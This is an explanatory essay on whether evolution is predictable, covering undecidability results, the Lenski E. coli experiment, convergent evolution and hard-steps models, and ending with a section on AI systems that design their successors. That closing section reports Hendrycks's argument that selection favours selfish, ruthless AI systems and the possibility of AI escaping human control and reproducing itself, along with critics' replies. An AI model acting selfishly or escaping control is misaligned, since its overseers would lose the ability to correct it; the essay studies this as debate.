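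Progress in this sense need not make organisms fitter, larger or more complex. Day accepts that the rising quantity may have no natural biological meaning, and that some readers may prefer to treat the theorem as a definition of progress. The theorem proves that evolution is progressive if and only if it is decidable, but it does not establish whether either is true. Day expects that it would be hard to use the theorem to find out.

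### Why running the model cannot rule out the 1918 strain

Suppose a forecaster runs a perfect open-ended model to answer Day's question of whether the 1918 influenza strain will cause another pandemic. If the pandemic appears in generation 40,000, the answer is yes. If it has not appeared even by generation 40 billion, it could still appear later. A closed model would eventually repeat itself, which would show that a pandemic that had not yet appeared never will, but an open-ended model never repeats. Day describes the difficulty as predicting "the places that evolution does not go".

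If the question is undecidable, no program can calculate, for every state, a generation by which that state must appear if it ever will. With such a program, a forecaster could run the model to that generation and check whether the state had appeared, which would make the question decidable.

Undecidability applies to the whole family of questions, one for each *x*, so a particular question may still have an easy answer. For example, if DNA could only grow longer, a strain shorter than every living one could never return. So even if influenza is not progressive, the theorem does not prove the question about 1918 unanswerable.

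The influenza question also differs from the one in the theorem. Day's *x* is a complete population, which an open-ended process never repeats exactly. The influenza question is whether any of the countless populations that could include the 1918 strain will occur.

Progress in Day's sense is not always enough to answer that. Suppose each generation adds one useless letter to everyone's DNA, while the useful part encodes the next program on a list of programs that stop. A forecaster can decide whether an exact population will ever occur, because the number of useless letters shows the only generation in which it could. But deciding whether a particular useful sequence will ever appear, with any number of useless letters, still requires solving the halting problem.

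Someone might try to predict traits instead of genetic states, for example by asking whether a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 will occur, whatever strain causes it. Day replies that this still means predicting whether evolution will enter a certain set of genetic states, so he expects the limits to remain in most cases. An exception would require the space of traits to be much simpler and the traits alone to be enough to predict the next generation.

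### How much order a forecaster needs

Day's definition of progress requires that each state have a different number and that this number rise in every generation. Two other conditions, which Day does not state, are also enough to decide whether an exact state will occur.

Suppose a program can calculate some quantity for any state, such as total DNA length, and that this quantity never falls during evolution and eventually passes every level. Many states may share the same value, and the quantity may stay constant for long periods. A forecaster can decide whether a state with the value 50 will occur by running the model until the quantity exceeds 50. If the state has not appeared by then, it never will, because the quantity never falls.

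A quantity that levels off is not enough. If it reaches 50 and stays there, the population may pass through an endless series of states that all have the value 50, and the forecaster may never know whether *x* will be among them. If it creeps towards an unknown limit, a state with a higher value may be out of reach or merely a long way off. (Bounded fitness comes up again in Kenneth Harris's model, under "A model of AI systems that design their successors".)

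This is why a quantity called free fitness does not solve the problem. Iwasa showed in 1988 that free fitness never falls in a broad class of evolutionary models that include chance. Day replies that those models have a finite number of states and settle into a stable pattern, so they are not open-ended. He adds that many different populations can have the same free fitness, so evolution could continue indefinitely without changing it. These shared values would not matter if free fitness were guaranteed to pass every level eventually, but it is not.

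The second law of thermodynamics does not help either, because it requires the total entropy of a physical system, roughly its disorder, to rise, but doesn't require the entropy of the living part to rise.

The other condition uses a partial order. Suppose every generation moves the population to a state higher in the order, and *x* has a known, finite number of states beneath it. The population can pass only through these states before reaching *x*, and it cannot visit any of them twice. If there are 11 states beneath *x*, then *x* must appear within 11 steps of the start if it appears at all. The forecaster can therefore find out whether *x* ever appears by running the model for 11 steps.

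For example, let each state be a pair of whole-number scores. Evolution starts at (0, 0), and every step raises at least one score and lowers neither. The states (3, 2) and (2, 3) cannot be ranked against each other, because each is ahead on one score. But only 11 states lie below (3, 2), so a forecaster can decide whether it will occur. If the population moves to (1, 3), the forecaster can already rule out (3, 2), because the second score can never fall from 3 to 2.

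Prediction can therefore still be possible without a total order. It can also be possible when competition is cyclic, because an observer sees every state in a finite cycle after one round. The partial-order method fails when infinitely many states lie below *x*. If fitness can take the values 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, a population could climb forever without reaching fitness 1, and watching it climb would never prove that it won't get there.

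### Chance and finite populations

Day extends the theorem to evolution that involves chance, where each generation has a set of possible states and the question is whether *x* ever has a probability above zero. The theorem still holds if the set is finite in each generation and a program can calculate it. Evolution counts as progressive if the lowest number among the newly possible states rises every time.

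A probability above zero is a weak standard. If every mutation has some tiny chance of happening and surviving, every state is possible, so the answer is always yes. Day doubts that real evolution is like this, since some DNA sequences are probably always lethal. He suggests asking instead whether the probability of *x* ever exceeds a small threshold, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. However, he only conjectures that the theorem holds in that case.

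A finite model eventually repeats itself, so every question about it is decidable in principle. To cover systems that are only effectively infinite, Day redefines a decidable question as one that can be answered within a fixed number of steps, however many states the system has. A similar theorem holds under this definition.

The new definition compares a series of ever larger systems that follow the same path until they begin to repeat. For any one finite system, prediction is limited by the time and memory that the calculation would take. That limit may be just as serious in practice as the halting problem, but it is a different kind of limit.

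### Predictions the theorem leaves untouched

The theorem assumes that biologists already have a model that predicts each generation from the one before, so it does not show that a predictive theory of evolution is impossible. Day thinks it is an open question whether they can build such a model for any but the simplest populations.

He also points out that mathematicians have kept making progress despite similar limits, and he expects biologists to keep improving short-term and local forecasts. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no system of axioms whose consequences a program can list will yield every true statement about whole numbers and no false ones. Day's result is closely related, because if such a system existed, a program could search its consequences until it found either "*x* occurs" or "*x* never occurs", and every such question would be decidable.

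Some long-term forecasts also remain possible, because the theorem applies only to predictions deduced from a model. Biologists expect microbes to evolve resistance to a new drug largely because they have seen it happen many times. This prediction is inductive and needs no complete model. Evolution under pressure from a drug may also be locally progressive, meaning that some measurable quantity keeps rising. Even if evolution as a whole is not progressive, a theory might still answer every question about drug resistance, because the theorem rules out only a single theory that answers every question about every possible state.

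### Whether growing complexity requires undecidability

Day's definition of open-ended evolution covers even a simple counter. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) use a stricter definition in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* and prove that any process that meets it must be undecidable in one respect.

One of their measures of complexity, sophistication, splits a short description of an object into a program that captures its structure and an input that captures whatever is random. Sophistication is the length of the program. A million zeros score low because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses also score low, because nearly all of their description is random input.

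Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call open-ended evolution strong if complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls back significantly. They treat a population as adapted when a short program can compute the environment from the population's state. They prove that if the complexity of adapted states grows in this way, no program can list the times at which those states occur.

To see why, suppose a program could list those times. The program and the number ten billion would then be enough to describe the ten-billionth time. The program stays the same length however far the list goes, and a larger number adds mostly random digits. So at infinitely many points on the list, sophistication would be barely higher than at the start.

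This supports the second premise of the general argument, but only in a strong form. Endless, steady growth of structure makes the times of adaptation undecidable, but an endless supply of new variants is not enough to make evolution undecidable. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' only example is a mathematical system first proposed by Gregory Chaitin. It would be hard to test whether living populations meet the growth condition, because sophistication depends on an object's shortest possible description, which no program can find in general.

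### Possibilities that nobody can list

Day assumes that a forecaster can list every possible state. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue that no one could list the possibilities that matter.

Longo and colleagues compare biology with physics, where a physicist first chooses the variables, such as position and momentum, that define a space of all possible states. Laws of motion and a starting point then determine a path through that space. In biology, they argue, the relevant variables are the functions of organs and organisms, and evolution keeps creating new ones.

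Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising. In their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, which left a sac that held both air and water and could serve a new purpose. The swim bladder then made it possible for a worm or bacterium to evolve to live only inside it. Selection did not favour the bladder for being a good home for worms. They say that the bladder "enables" the worm to evolve but does not cause it to.

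They then argue that nobody could name every feature of the human body that might acquire a new use in the next three million years, because that would require naming all the environments in which selection might act and knowing when the list was complete. They conclude that the uses of any body part are "indefinite and unorderable", so no program can list them. Without a list of possible outcomes, like the six faces of a die, a forecaster cannot assign probabilities either.

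Later papers make the same claim more strongly. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) argues that we cannot deduce the evolution of life with any mathematics based on set theory. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) concludes that physics alone cannot explain it.

One objection is that possible DNA sequences can be listed in order of length, so a perfect model could produce the genes of a fish with a swim bladder even if no one had thought of swim bladders. Longo and colleagues would answer that selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings, so nobody could write the model without knowing which features will matter. That is a serious practical difficulty, but a function may still follow from a detailed enough physical model even if nobody has named it. The swim bladder example shows more clearly that forecasters may not know which questions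 to ask.

The fact that nobody can name all the uses also doesn't show that no program can list them. No one can name every whole number, yet a simple rule generates them all. Longo and colleagues reply that the infinite spaces of physics have symmetries that allow a short description, and that biology has no stable symmetries of this kind. Their argument is a reason to doubt that a short rule exists, but it is not a proof like Turing's.

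Critics have also questioned the philosophy behind the claim. In *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, Bugbee found that the arguments for an earlier version, in Kauffman's book *Investigations*, "do not succeed", although he thought the philosopher Charles Peirce's work could supply better ones. *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible* objects that Kauffman's theory depends on metaphysical commitments, including scientific realism, and that some of these commitments are unstated.

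In some simple cases, researchers can list the possible forms. Fontana's *The Topology of the Possible* uses RNA folding as a small model of development, with the sequence as the genotype and the folded shape as the phenotype. An RNA molecule of a fixed length has a finite number of possible pairing patterns between its letters. This answers only part of the claim, because listing the shapes does not list their uses. Wagner (2012) argues more broadly that the variation in form available to selection is highly structured, which suggests that forecasters may learn something about what can come next without a complete list.

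Longo and colleagues themselves leave room for prediction. They allow that biologists may define a space of possibilities "locally", and they cite the similar eyes of octopuses and vertebrates as evidence that evolution is not simply random.

### Processes with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Such processes have no shortcut like the one that lets astronomers calculate the date of an eclipse without simulating every second until then.

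This limit applies even to questions with a date, which are always decidable in Day's model, and to some progressive processes. If a population's number rises every generation, a forecaster can always decide whether state *x* will occur, but may have to work through every generation first.

Wolfram's *Foundations of Biological Evolution* illustrates the idea with patterns of coloured cells. A short set of rules acts as the genotype, and the pattern it grows from a single cell is the phenotype. The program repeatedly mutates one rule at random and keeps the change if the new pattern is at least as fit as the old one. In one version, fitness is the number of steps a pattern grows before it dies out, and a pattern that never dies out scores zero.

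Each run produced patterns that lasted a long time in very different and complicated ways. Selecting for width instead of height gave patterns that looked surprisingly similar. Wolfram concludes that the "dominant force" in the model is computational irreducibility rather than selection.

He also mapped whole families of rules. One family has 2,147,483,648 rule sets but only 3,137 distinct patterns. Evolution from a simple starting pattern could reach 2,407 of them, and 984 of those were dead ends, where no single mutation led to a fitter pattern. Only 1,260 of the 606,081 possible paths, about 0.2%, led to a pattern with the longest lifetime, 308 steps.

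With such a map, anyone can look up which patterns evolution can reach, which will stop it and which paths lead to a chosen target. Wolfram had to run the rules to make the map, so it does not refute irreducibility. But it shows that an irreducible process can still allow complete forecasts of what is reachable if the number of possibilities is small.

In an unlimited family of rules, the fitness score might be impossible to compute. A pattern that never dies out scores zero, but assigning that score requires knowing that the pattern will never die out, and for some families of rules that is the halting problem. A forecaster might then be unable to calculate even the next step of evolution, which Day's theorem assumes can be done.

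A complicated pattern also does not rule out a shortcut for predicting it. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove a narrower kind of irreducibility, about the length of descriptions. In their model, the shortest description of the state at time *t* and the shortest description of *t* itself differ in length by at most a fixed amount that depends on the system. "The state after a million steps" is a short description, however long the state takes to calculate. The result therefore limits how much a description of the future can be compressed, but does not establish how much computation a prediction requires.

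Even when there is no shortcut for predicting the exact pattern, some of its features may be predictable. Wolfram also selected for patterns with a particular ratio of height to width. Larger sets of rules generally let evolution get closer to that ratio, although the resulting patterns were often hard to understand.

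## What repeats when evolution is run again

Biologists can test whether evolution repeats itself by starting several identical populations and seeing whether they evolve alike, or by comparing separate lineages that have faced the same problem in nature. How much repeats depends on what kind of prediction they are testing.

### Twelve flasks and one curve

Every day, Lenski's team moves 0.1 millilitres of each *E. coli* culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh broth. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 75 days the team freezes samples that it can later revive. In November 2025 it froze samples from generation 82,500, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025).

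In this experiment, a fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria grow 50% faster than the ancestor when the two share a flask. But *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the average fitness *w* over the first 50,000 generations. One has a ceiling:

*w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* ÷ (*t* + 4,431),

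where *t* is the number of generations. Fitness on this curve can never pass 1.7007. The other is a power law, which slows down but has no upper limit:

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095.

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 82,500 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

When the team fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted later fitness, but the curve with a ceiling underestimated it.

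In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested both curves on 10,000 further generations. They ran more than 1,100 contests with nine of the twelve populations, since the other three no longer suited the standard test. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the curve with a ceiling 1.3%, so both underestimated the improvement.

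*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces such a curve. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so many of these mutations are lost, and a given mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit.

These results are evidence against a ceiling at 1.7, but a curve with a much higher limit might fit just as well. Under the power law, fitness would not reach twice its generation 60,000 level until about generation 89 million, which would take some 37,000 years at the present pace. Lenski and colleagues note that even after millions of generations, the predicted growth rates would be within the range that some bacteria already achieve in ideal conditions. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish endless improvement from a distant limit, though the difference hardly matters for a forecast of the next few centuries.

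A rising curve would also mean little if later bacteria could lose to earlier ones, as the yeast clone lost to its ancestor. An earlier study tested for this with hundreds of contests among 21 samples from one of the populations and found no significant departure from a consistent ranking.

The average fitness of several populations is easier to predict than the fitness of any one. Lenski and colleagues found that three populations with mutation rates about 100 times the normal level were fitter than the other six at every measurement. One of those six had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000 and then improved the least, although under the model the least fit population should improve fastest. Even among the remaining five, which had neither peculiarity, fitness varied by 1% to 2%.

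### An innovation in one flask

The same experiment produced the citrate eaters, which no curve predicted. Blount and his colleagues thawed earlier samples from the population and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared in only a few cultures, all descended from cells of generation 20,000 or later. By then the population had acquired mutations that made citrate use easier to evolve. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, describe this as historical contingency, meaning that later mutations help only if particular earlier ones have occurred.

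Citrate use has evolved only once in the twelve populations, which is too little evidence for a precise forecast. If, for simplicity, we assume that each population has the same small chance of evolving it in every generation, we can estimate the rate from the roughly 940,000 generations that the populations have together gone through without the ability. At one appearance in that many generations, the chance that at least one of the other eleven populations will evolve citrate use in the next 50,000 generations is about 44%. But the usual 95% interval for the rate runs from roughly a fortieth of this estimate to five and a half times as much, so the chance could be anything from under 2% to about 96%.

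How rarely citrate use evolves also depends on the conditions. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no second population in the long-term experiment has evolved it in the 20 years since the first did. They are parties to a dispute about what this means. In 2016 they and their colleagues reported that *E. coli* evolves citrate use repeatedly, sometimes within 100 generations, when an experiment selects for it directly.

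### The same genes, but seldom the same mutations

Lenski's twelve populations often have beneficial mutations in the same genes, and some genes have changed in most or all of the populations. Very few of those mutations are identical changes to the DNA sequence.

Exact repeats occur, and not always because they are useful. The experiment began with two nearly identical strains that differ by one mutation in a gene for digesting the sugar arabinose. The mutation changes the colour of colonies on a test plate but does not affect fitness in the flasks. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment reports that around generation 80,500 one population precisely reversed this mutation, the first time any had done so. The reversal may have occurred because that site mutates unusually often. The altered cells then seem to have taken over because they also carried a separate beneficial mutation.

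Evolution was much more repetitive in bacteria that were close to starvation. In July 2015 Zion and her colleagues put *E. coli* into five flasks of rich broth and never fed them again. The survivors have lived on the remains of dead cells. Over the first six years the team sequenced 637 clones. In the clones without raised mutation rates, about 88.5% of the mutations fell in 265 stretches of DNA that had changed in at least two flasks. These stretches make up only 5.7% of the genome.

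The order of events also repeated. More than 90% of the clones had a mutation in one of two genes for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. Lineages with one of these mutations arose early in all five flasks and were undetectable by day 127. Lineages with another also arose in all five, and they remained common for years in the three flasks that fast-mutating strains did not take over.

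Zion and colleagues also found that about a third of the repeatedly mutated stretches tended to mutate together with at least one other. In most of these pairs, one stretch always mutated before the other. The first mutation makes the second more likely, so this dependence on history, which biologists usually treat as an obstacle to prediction, would help a forecaster who had already seen the first.

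Starting from a different species changes the result. N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*) grew fission yeast for 10,000 generations under the same conditions as an earlier experiment with budding (baker's) yeast. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. Ten of the 15 populations remained after the others were lost to contamination and pipetting errors.

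All ten fission yeast populations became fitter, as the budding yeast had. But they gained less, even though their ancestor was less fit in this environment than the budding yeast's and so might have had more room to improve. In budding yeast, the genes that mutated repeatedly were mostly involved in making adenine (one of the letters of DNA), in mating and in a growth-signalling pathway. In fission yeast, most were involved in coping with a lack of oxygen. The most common adaptation was a change in how the cells process sugar that made them less dependent on oxygen, and it appeared mainly in gene activity rather than gene sequences. Some wild fission yeasts have evolved in a similar way. N'Guessan and colleagues conclude that outcomes repeat within a species but involve different genes in different species.

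### Forecasts published in advance

Finding that replicates evolve alike is not the same as predicting what they will do. A stricter test is to publish a forecast for species that nobody has yet put through the experiment. Pentz, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species*, did this with *Pseudomonas* bacteria. In a still tube of broth, oxygen soon runs short except at the surface, so selection favours mutants that stick together and form a mat there. The team had studied such mutants in two species and in 2021 published eight predictions for others. It then grew two of these, *P. syringae* and *P. savastanoi*, for seven days. The results for four of the predictions were:

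| Prediction | *P. syringae* | *P. savastanoi* |
|---|---|---|
| Mat-forming mutants will evolve | In 32 of 100 populations | In 37 of 90 populations |
| Most mutations will affect the Wsp pathway, or Mws where the species has it | 30 of 32 | 34 of 37 |
| The gene *wspF* will be among the main targets | No mutations | No mutations |
| The mat will use cellulose (*P. syringae*) or a sugar polymer called Psl (*P. savastanoi*) | Cellulose | Alginate, not Psl |

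The team correctly predicted the trait and the genetic pathway but got one of the main genes wrong. *wspF* inhibits the Wsp pathway, and an inhibitor is usually easy to disable because many different mutations can do it. The *wspF* mutants that the team engineered could invade a population of ordinary bacteria but lost to the most common kind of mat-former. *wspA*, which had never appeared in the same experiment with the two earlier species, accounted for 17 of the 32 mutants in *P. syringae* and 14 of the 37 in *P. savastanoi*.

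Fitness alone would not have given the right forecast either. The team built one *P. syringae* mutant that was fitter than the most common natural one, but it never appeared in the 100 populations. Pentz and colleagues attribute the limits on detailed prediction to differences between species in the fitness effects of mutations and in where mutations are most frequent. The team predicted the trait correctly for the species as a whole, but did not predict which third or so of the tubes would yield a mat-former within a week.

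### Why broad predictions succeed where exact ones fail

One reason is that many genetic changes can have the same effect. Suppose that 20 different mutations would each let a bacterium live at the surface, and that all are equally likely. A forecast of the trait is right whichever mutation occurs, but a forecast of the mutation has only a one in 20 chance of being right. If four more traits then evolve, each through one of 20 equally likely mutations, the chance of naming all five mutations correctly is one in 3.2 million, though a forecast of the five traits may still be right.

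Averages are predictable for a related reason. The total of 100 dice will fall between 316 and 384 about 95% of the time, even though nobody can predict a single roll. A fitness curve likewise combines the effects of many mutations in many populations, so it can be regular even when the individual mutations are unpredictable.

*Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* uses simulations to study when similar traits have similar genetic causes. In its model, each of an organism's traits is a weighted sum of the activity levels of its regulatory genes. Suppose two genes have activities *x* and *y*, and one trait equals *x* + *y*. If selection favours a value of 10 for that trait, one lineage may evolve activities of 3 and 7 and another 8 and 2. If selection also favours a value of 4 for a second trait, *x* − *y*, every lineage that adapts fully must have activities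 of 7 and 3.

Each simulation run had 50 regulatory genes and 20 lineages. When the lineages started from different states, their patterns of gene activity generally ended up more alike the more traits were under selection. When all the lineages started from the same state, they were most alike if selection acted on few traits or very many. With few traits, they hardly had to change from that state. This may explain why animals as different as insects and vertebrates use related genes to build eyes and limbs that evolved separately.

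But the model is deliberately simple, and the effect weakened when the genes' influence on the traits could evolve. Lineages facing more demands also adapted less well. So the simulations suggest that when complex traits evolve, they will use similar genes, but not that they are likely to evolve.

Physics can narrow the options too. Water resists a blunt body moving at speed, which is why sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs are all streamlined. A forecaster who knows an animal will hunt by swimming fast can predict its rough shape without knowing anything about its genes.

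### Convergence over millions of years

The experiments cover short spans of evolution. At 25 years per generation, 82,500 human generations would take about two million years. Successful extrapolations have covered even shorter spans. Lenski and colleagues fitted a curve to 50,000 generations and tested it on the next 10,000, which would take humans 250,000 years. All these microbes also lived under tightly controlled conditions, without predators, migration or a changing climate. Claims about hundreds of millions of years have to rest on comparisons between living and fossil species.

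Conway Morris argues from such comparisons that life has few workable options. Tobler and colleagues summarise this view with his image of evolution as a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the sea.

Plants provide some of the best examples of repeated evolution. C4 photosynthesis concentrates carbon dioxide around the enzyme that captures it, and CAM photosynthesis saves water by taking in carbon dioxide at night. Both are complex, yet C4 has evolved independently at least 61 times and CAM at least 66 times, according to Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*. The function of C4 repeated more closely than the enzymes, chemical pathways and leaf structures behind it, which differed between lineages.

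One argument on Gould's side is that lists of convergences leave out the lineages that could have benefited from a trait but never evolved it. Sixty-one origins would be impressive if 70 lineages could have benefited, but not if 6,000 could have, and nobody knows the true number. Some useful traits, such as the elephant's trunk, have evolved only once or in very few groups. Scossa and colleagues give the examples of paclitaxel and vinblastine, two compounds now used as cancer drugs that are found in only a few plants, and suggest that their complicated chemistry is the reason.

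Convergence can also happen without selection favouring one solution. Scossa and colleagues list chance and constraints on what an organism can develop as other causes, and say that it is very difficult to tell which of the three was responsible in a given case. Convergent lineages may also evolve alike because they inherited the same genes from a shared ancestor, so a replay from before those genes existed might have a different outcome.

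Not every difference is an accident. Tobler and colleagues compared ten lineages of fish, some separated by more than 40 million years, that had each moved into springs full of toxic hydrogen sulfide. They counted the genes whose activity had shifted in the same way in both lineages of a pair, and did this for all 45 possible pairs rather than only those that had evolved similarly.

The number of shifts each pair shared ranged from 0 to 412. Pairs from springs with similar water and climate shared more, and how closely the fish were related had no detectable effect. Much of the variation that looks like chance may therefore be a response to differences between the springs. This is a correlation, and the team had no reliable dates for when most of the lineages colonised their springs. Three species that share a single spring had similar patterns of gene activity but little sign of similar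 DNA changes.

### Whether intelligence would evolve again

Intelligence looks like a repeated outcome if it is defined broadly as flexible problem-solving, which has clearly evolved several times. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to pull insects out of holes, although their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago and their brains are organised differently. Octopuses can solve puzzles and open containers, and their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system.

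Only the human lineage has developed language or technology that builds on itself over generations. Crows and octopuses have had tens of millions of years without developing either. So "intelligence will evolve again" may be a safe prediction or a bold one, depending on how closely the forecaster thinks the new intelligence must resemble ours to count.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues that the long rise from microbes to humans does not show that such a rise is likely. The evidence is subject to an observer selection effect, because only places where intelligence arose contain anyone to examine it. Bostrom supposes that on 99.9% of planets with life, it dies out before producing anyone who could wonder about its origin. The inhabitants of the remaining 0.1% would still look back on an unbroken record of success, just as we do.

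Suppose that intelligence arises either on one living planet in ten or on one in a million, and that the universe has enough planets for it to arise somewhere in both cases. Every observer would then live on a planet where intelligence arose, so finding ourselves on one is no reason to prefer either hypothesis. Some philosophers disagree, holding that our existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers, which here means the one-in-ten rate.

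The selection effect has less bearing on the evidence from crows and octopuses, because people could exist to study the question even if no other animal on Earth were clever. That evidence suggests that once a planet has animals with nervous systems, problem-solving is not hard to evolve. But the selection effect still applies to everything humans, crows and octopuses have in common, such as complex cells and an atmosphere rich in oxygen. Even if those are extremely rare, we would find ourselves on a planet that has them.

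The physicist Brandon Carter tried to learn something from the timing. In the "hard steps" model, which he introduced in 1983, intelligence requires *n* steps in a row, and each would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. On the rare planets where they are completed within the habitable period *T*, the chance that this has happened by time *t* is

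(*t* ÷ *T*)^*n*,

and the average time of completion is *T* × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). The more hard steps there are, the closer to the end of the period intelligence should appear.

Suppose that Earth has been habitable for four billion years and will remain so for one billion more, until the brightening Sun makes it too hot. Humans then arrived four fifths of the way through, which is the average arrival time under the model if four hard steps were needed. Proponents have suggested that the origins of life and of complex cells may have been among them. But one arrival time is weak evidence, because the model makes arrival at that moment only about twice as likely with four hard steps as with one. The model also assumes that intelligence is rare.

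Mills, Macalady, Frank and Wright (2025) challenge that assumption in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that the steps may not have been improbable, and that each may have become possible only after conditions on Earth changed. For instance, animals could not have evolved before there was enough oxygen. On this view, humans evolved late because those conditions changed slowly.

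Defenders of hard steps point out that some of the proposed steps seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace, or that the first lineage to take it may have prevented others from following. Traces of a second, extinct lineage that took one of these steps would support their view. Evidence that a step happened soon after the environment first permitted it would also support their view, though an improbable step could happen early by luck.

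One success on a planet is weaker evidence that an outcome is improbable than one success among twelve flasks, because the first success on a planet can block later ones. A species that spreads across Earth can take over the opportunities that a later one would have needed. The flasks are sealed off from each other, so the first citrate eaters could not have stopped the other eleven populations from evolving the same ability.

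## A model of AI systems that design their successors

In biological evolution, new variants arise by mutation, without foresight. AI systems, however, already help design the next generation of AI systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If people keep running the successors that do well and drop the others, the result is still a kind of evolution, but new variants come mainly from design instead of random mutation.

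### Hendrycks's argument and its critics

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that such evolution would produce selfish AI systems. He started from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, an online essay about the argument, illustrates how AI systems could meet them: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini differ; GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a line of descent; and market competition eliminates unsuccessful models.

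Hendrycks then argued that natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example among relatives or between partners who return favours. He thought these circumstances were unlikely to apply to AI systems far more capable than humans, so he expected the most ruthless systems to win.

In the 2025 philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them and still differ greatly from the evolution of wild animals. For instance, they say Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether variation among AI systems will come from copying errors or from deliberate changes. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes. Developers also borrow improvements from each other, which mixes the lines of descent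 and weakens the effect of selection.

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that people choose which systems to develop further and can foresee some of the consequences. They compare this to domestication. As Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and dog breeders have used that control to select against aggression towards people. Fierce competition among breeders can therefore produce gentle dogs. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make highly capable AI systems dangerous if they escaped human control and reproduced by themselves.

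The dispute shows that a forecaster needs to know how new variants arise and who decides which of them reproduce, as well as whether selection occurs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors, often with large changes, while humans control how much each program reproduces.

### What changes when mutations are not small

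Harris starts from a standard biological model with a finite number of genotypes. Each has a fixed fitness and fixed probabilities of producing offspring of the other genotypes by mutation.

The Price equation, which George Price first published in 1970, splits the change in the average of any trait into an effect of selection and an effect of mutation. Let *z* be an individual's value for the trait, *f* its fitness and *z*′ the average value among its offspring. If *m* is the average fitness of the population, then

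change in average *z* = Cov(*f*, *z*) ÷ *m* + average of (*z*′ − *z*).

The covariance, Cov(*f*, *z*), is positive if fitter individuals tend to have higher values of the trait, and selection then raises the average. The last term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

The trait can be fitness itself. The covariance then becomes the variance of fitness, and the equation reads

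change in *m* = Var(*f*) ÷ *m* + average of (*f*′ − *f*).

Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and the other half has fitness 3, so the average is 2 and the variance is 1. If all offspring are identical to their parents, average fitness rises by 1 ÷ 2, to 2.5. Now suppose mutation reduces the average fitness of the fitter half's offspring from 3 to 2. These offspring make up three quarters of the next generation, so mutation subtracts 0.75 and average fitness falls to 1.75.

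Without mutation, the last term is zero. Since a variance cannot be negative, average fitness can never fall. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

Mutation removes that guarantee, but the long-run outcome is still predictable. A population with a finite number of genotypes normally settles into one fixed mixture, whatever its starting point. The mixture depends only on the fitness values and the mutation probabilities.

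The fittest genotype does not necessarily do best in this mixture. Harris calculates growth rates for bell-shaped fitness peaks, including two in a space of two traits. One peak has a height of 2 but is only as wide as a typical mutation is large, so many offspring land far down its slopes, and a population there multiplies by about 0.76 per generation. The other is half as high but ten times as wide, and a population there multiplies by about 0.90. The population on the lower peak therefore comes to dominate. Biologists call this effect the survival of the flattest and have observed it in viruses.

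Harris argues that none of this carries over to AI systems that design their successors. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so the last term of the Price equation can be a large positive or negative number. There is also no reason to expect a fixed mixture, because the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, and programs may keep growing as hardware improves.

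### Programs on an infinite tree

In Harris's model, programs form an infinite tree with a single root. Each program has fixed probabilities of proposing various successors. Its fitness is the amount of computing resources people allocate to its descendants. For example, a program with fitness 2 and two equally likely successors contributes one unit of each successor to the next generation.

People can set a program's fitness by measuring how well it performs a task or by judging it in conversation, but they cannot choose which successors it proposes, because those follow mechanically from its code.

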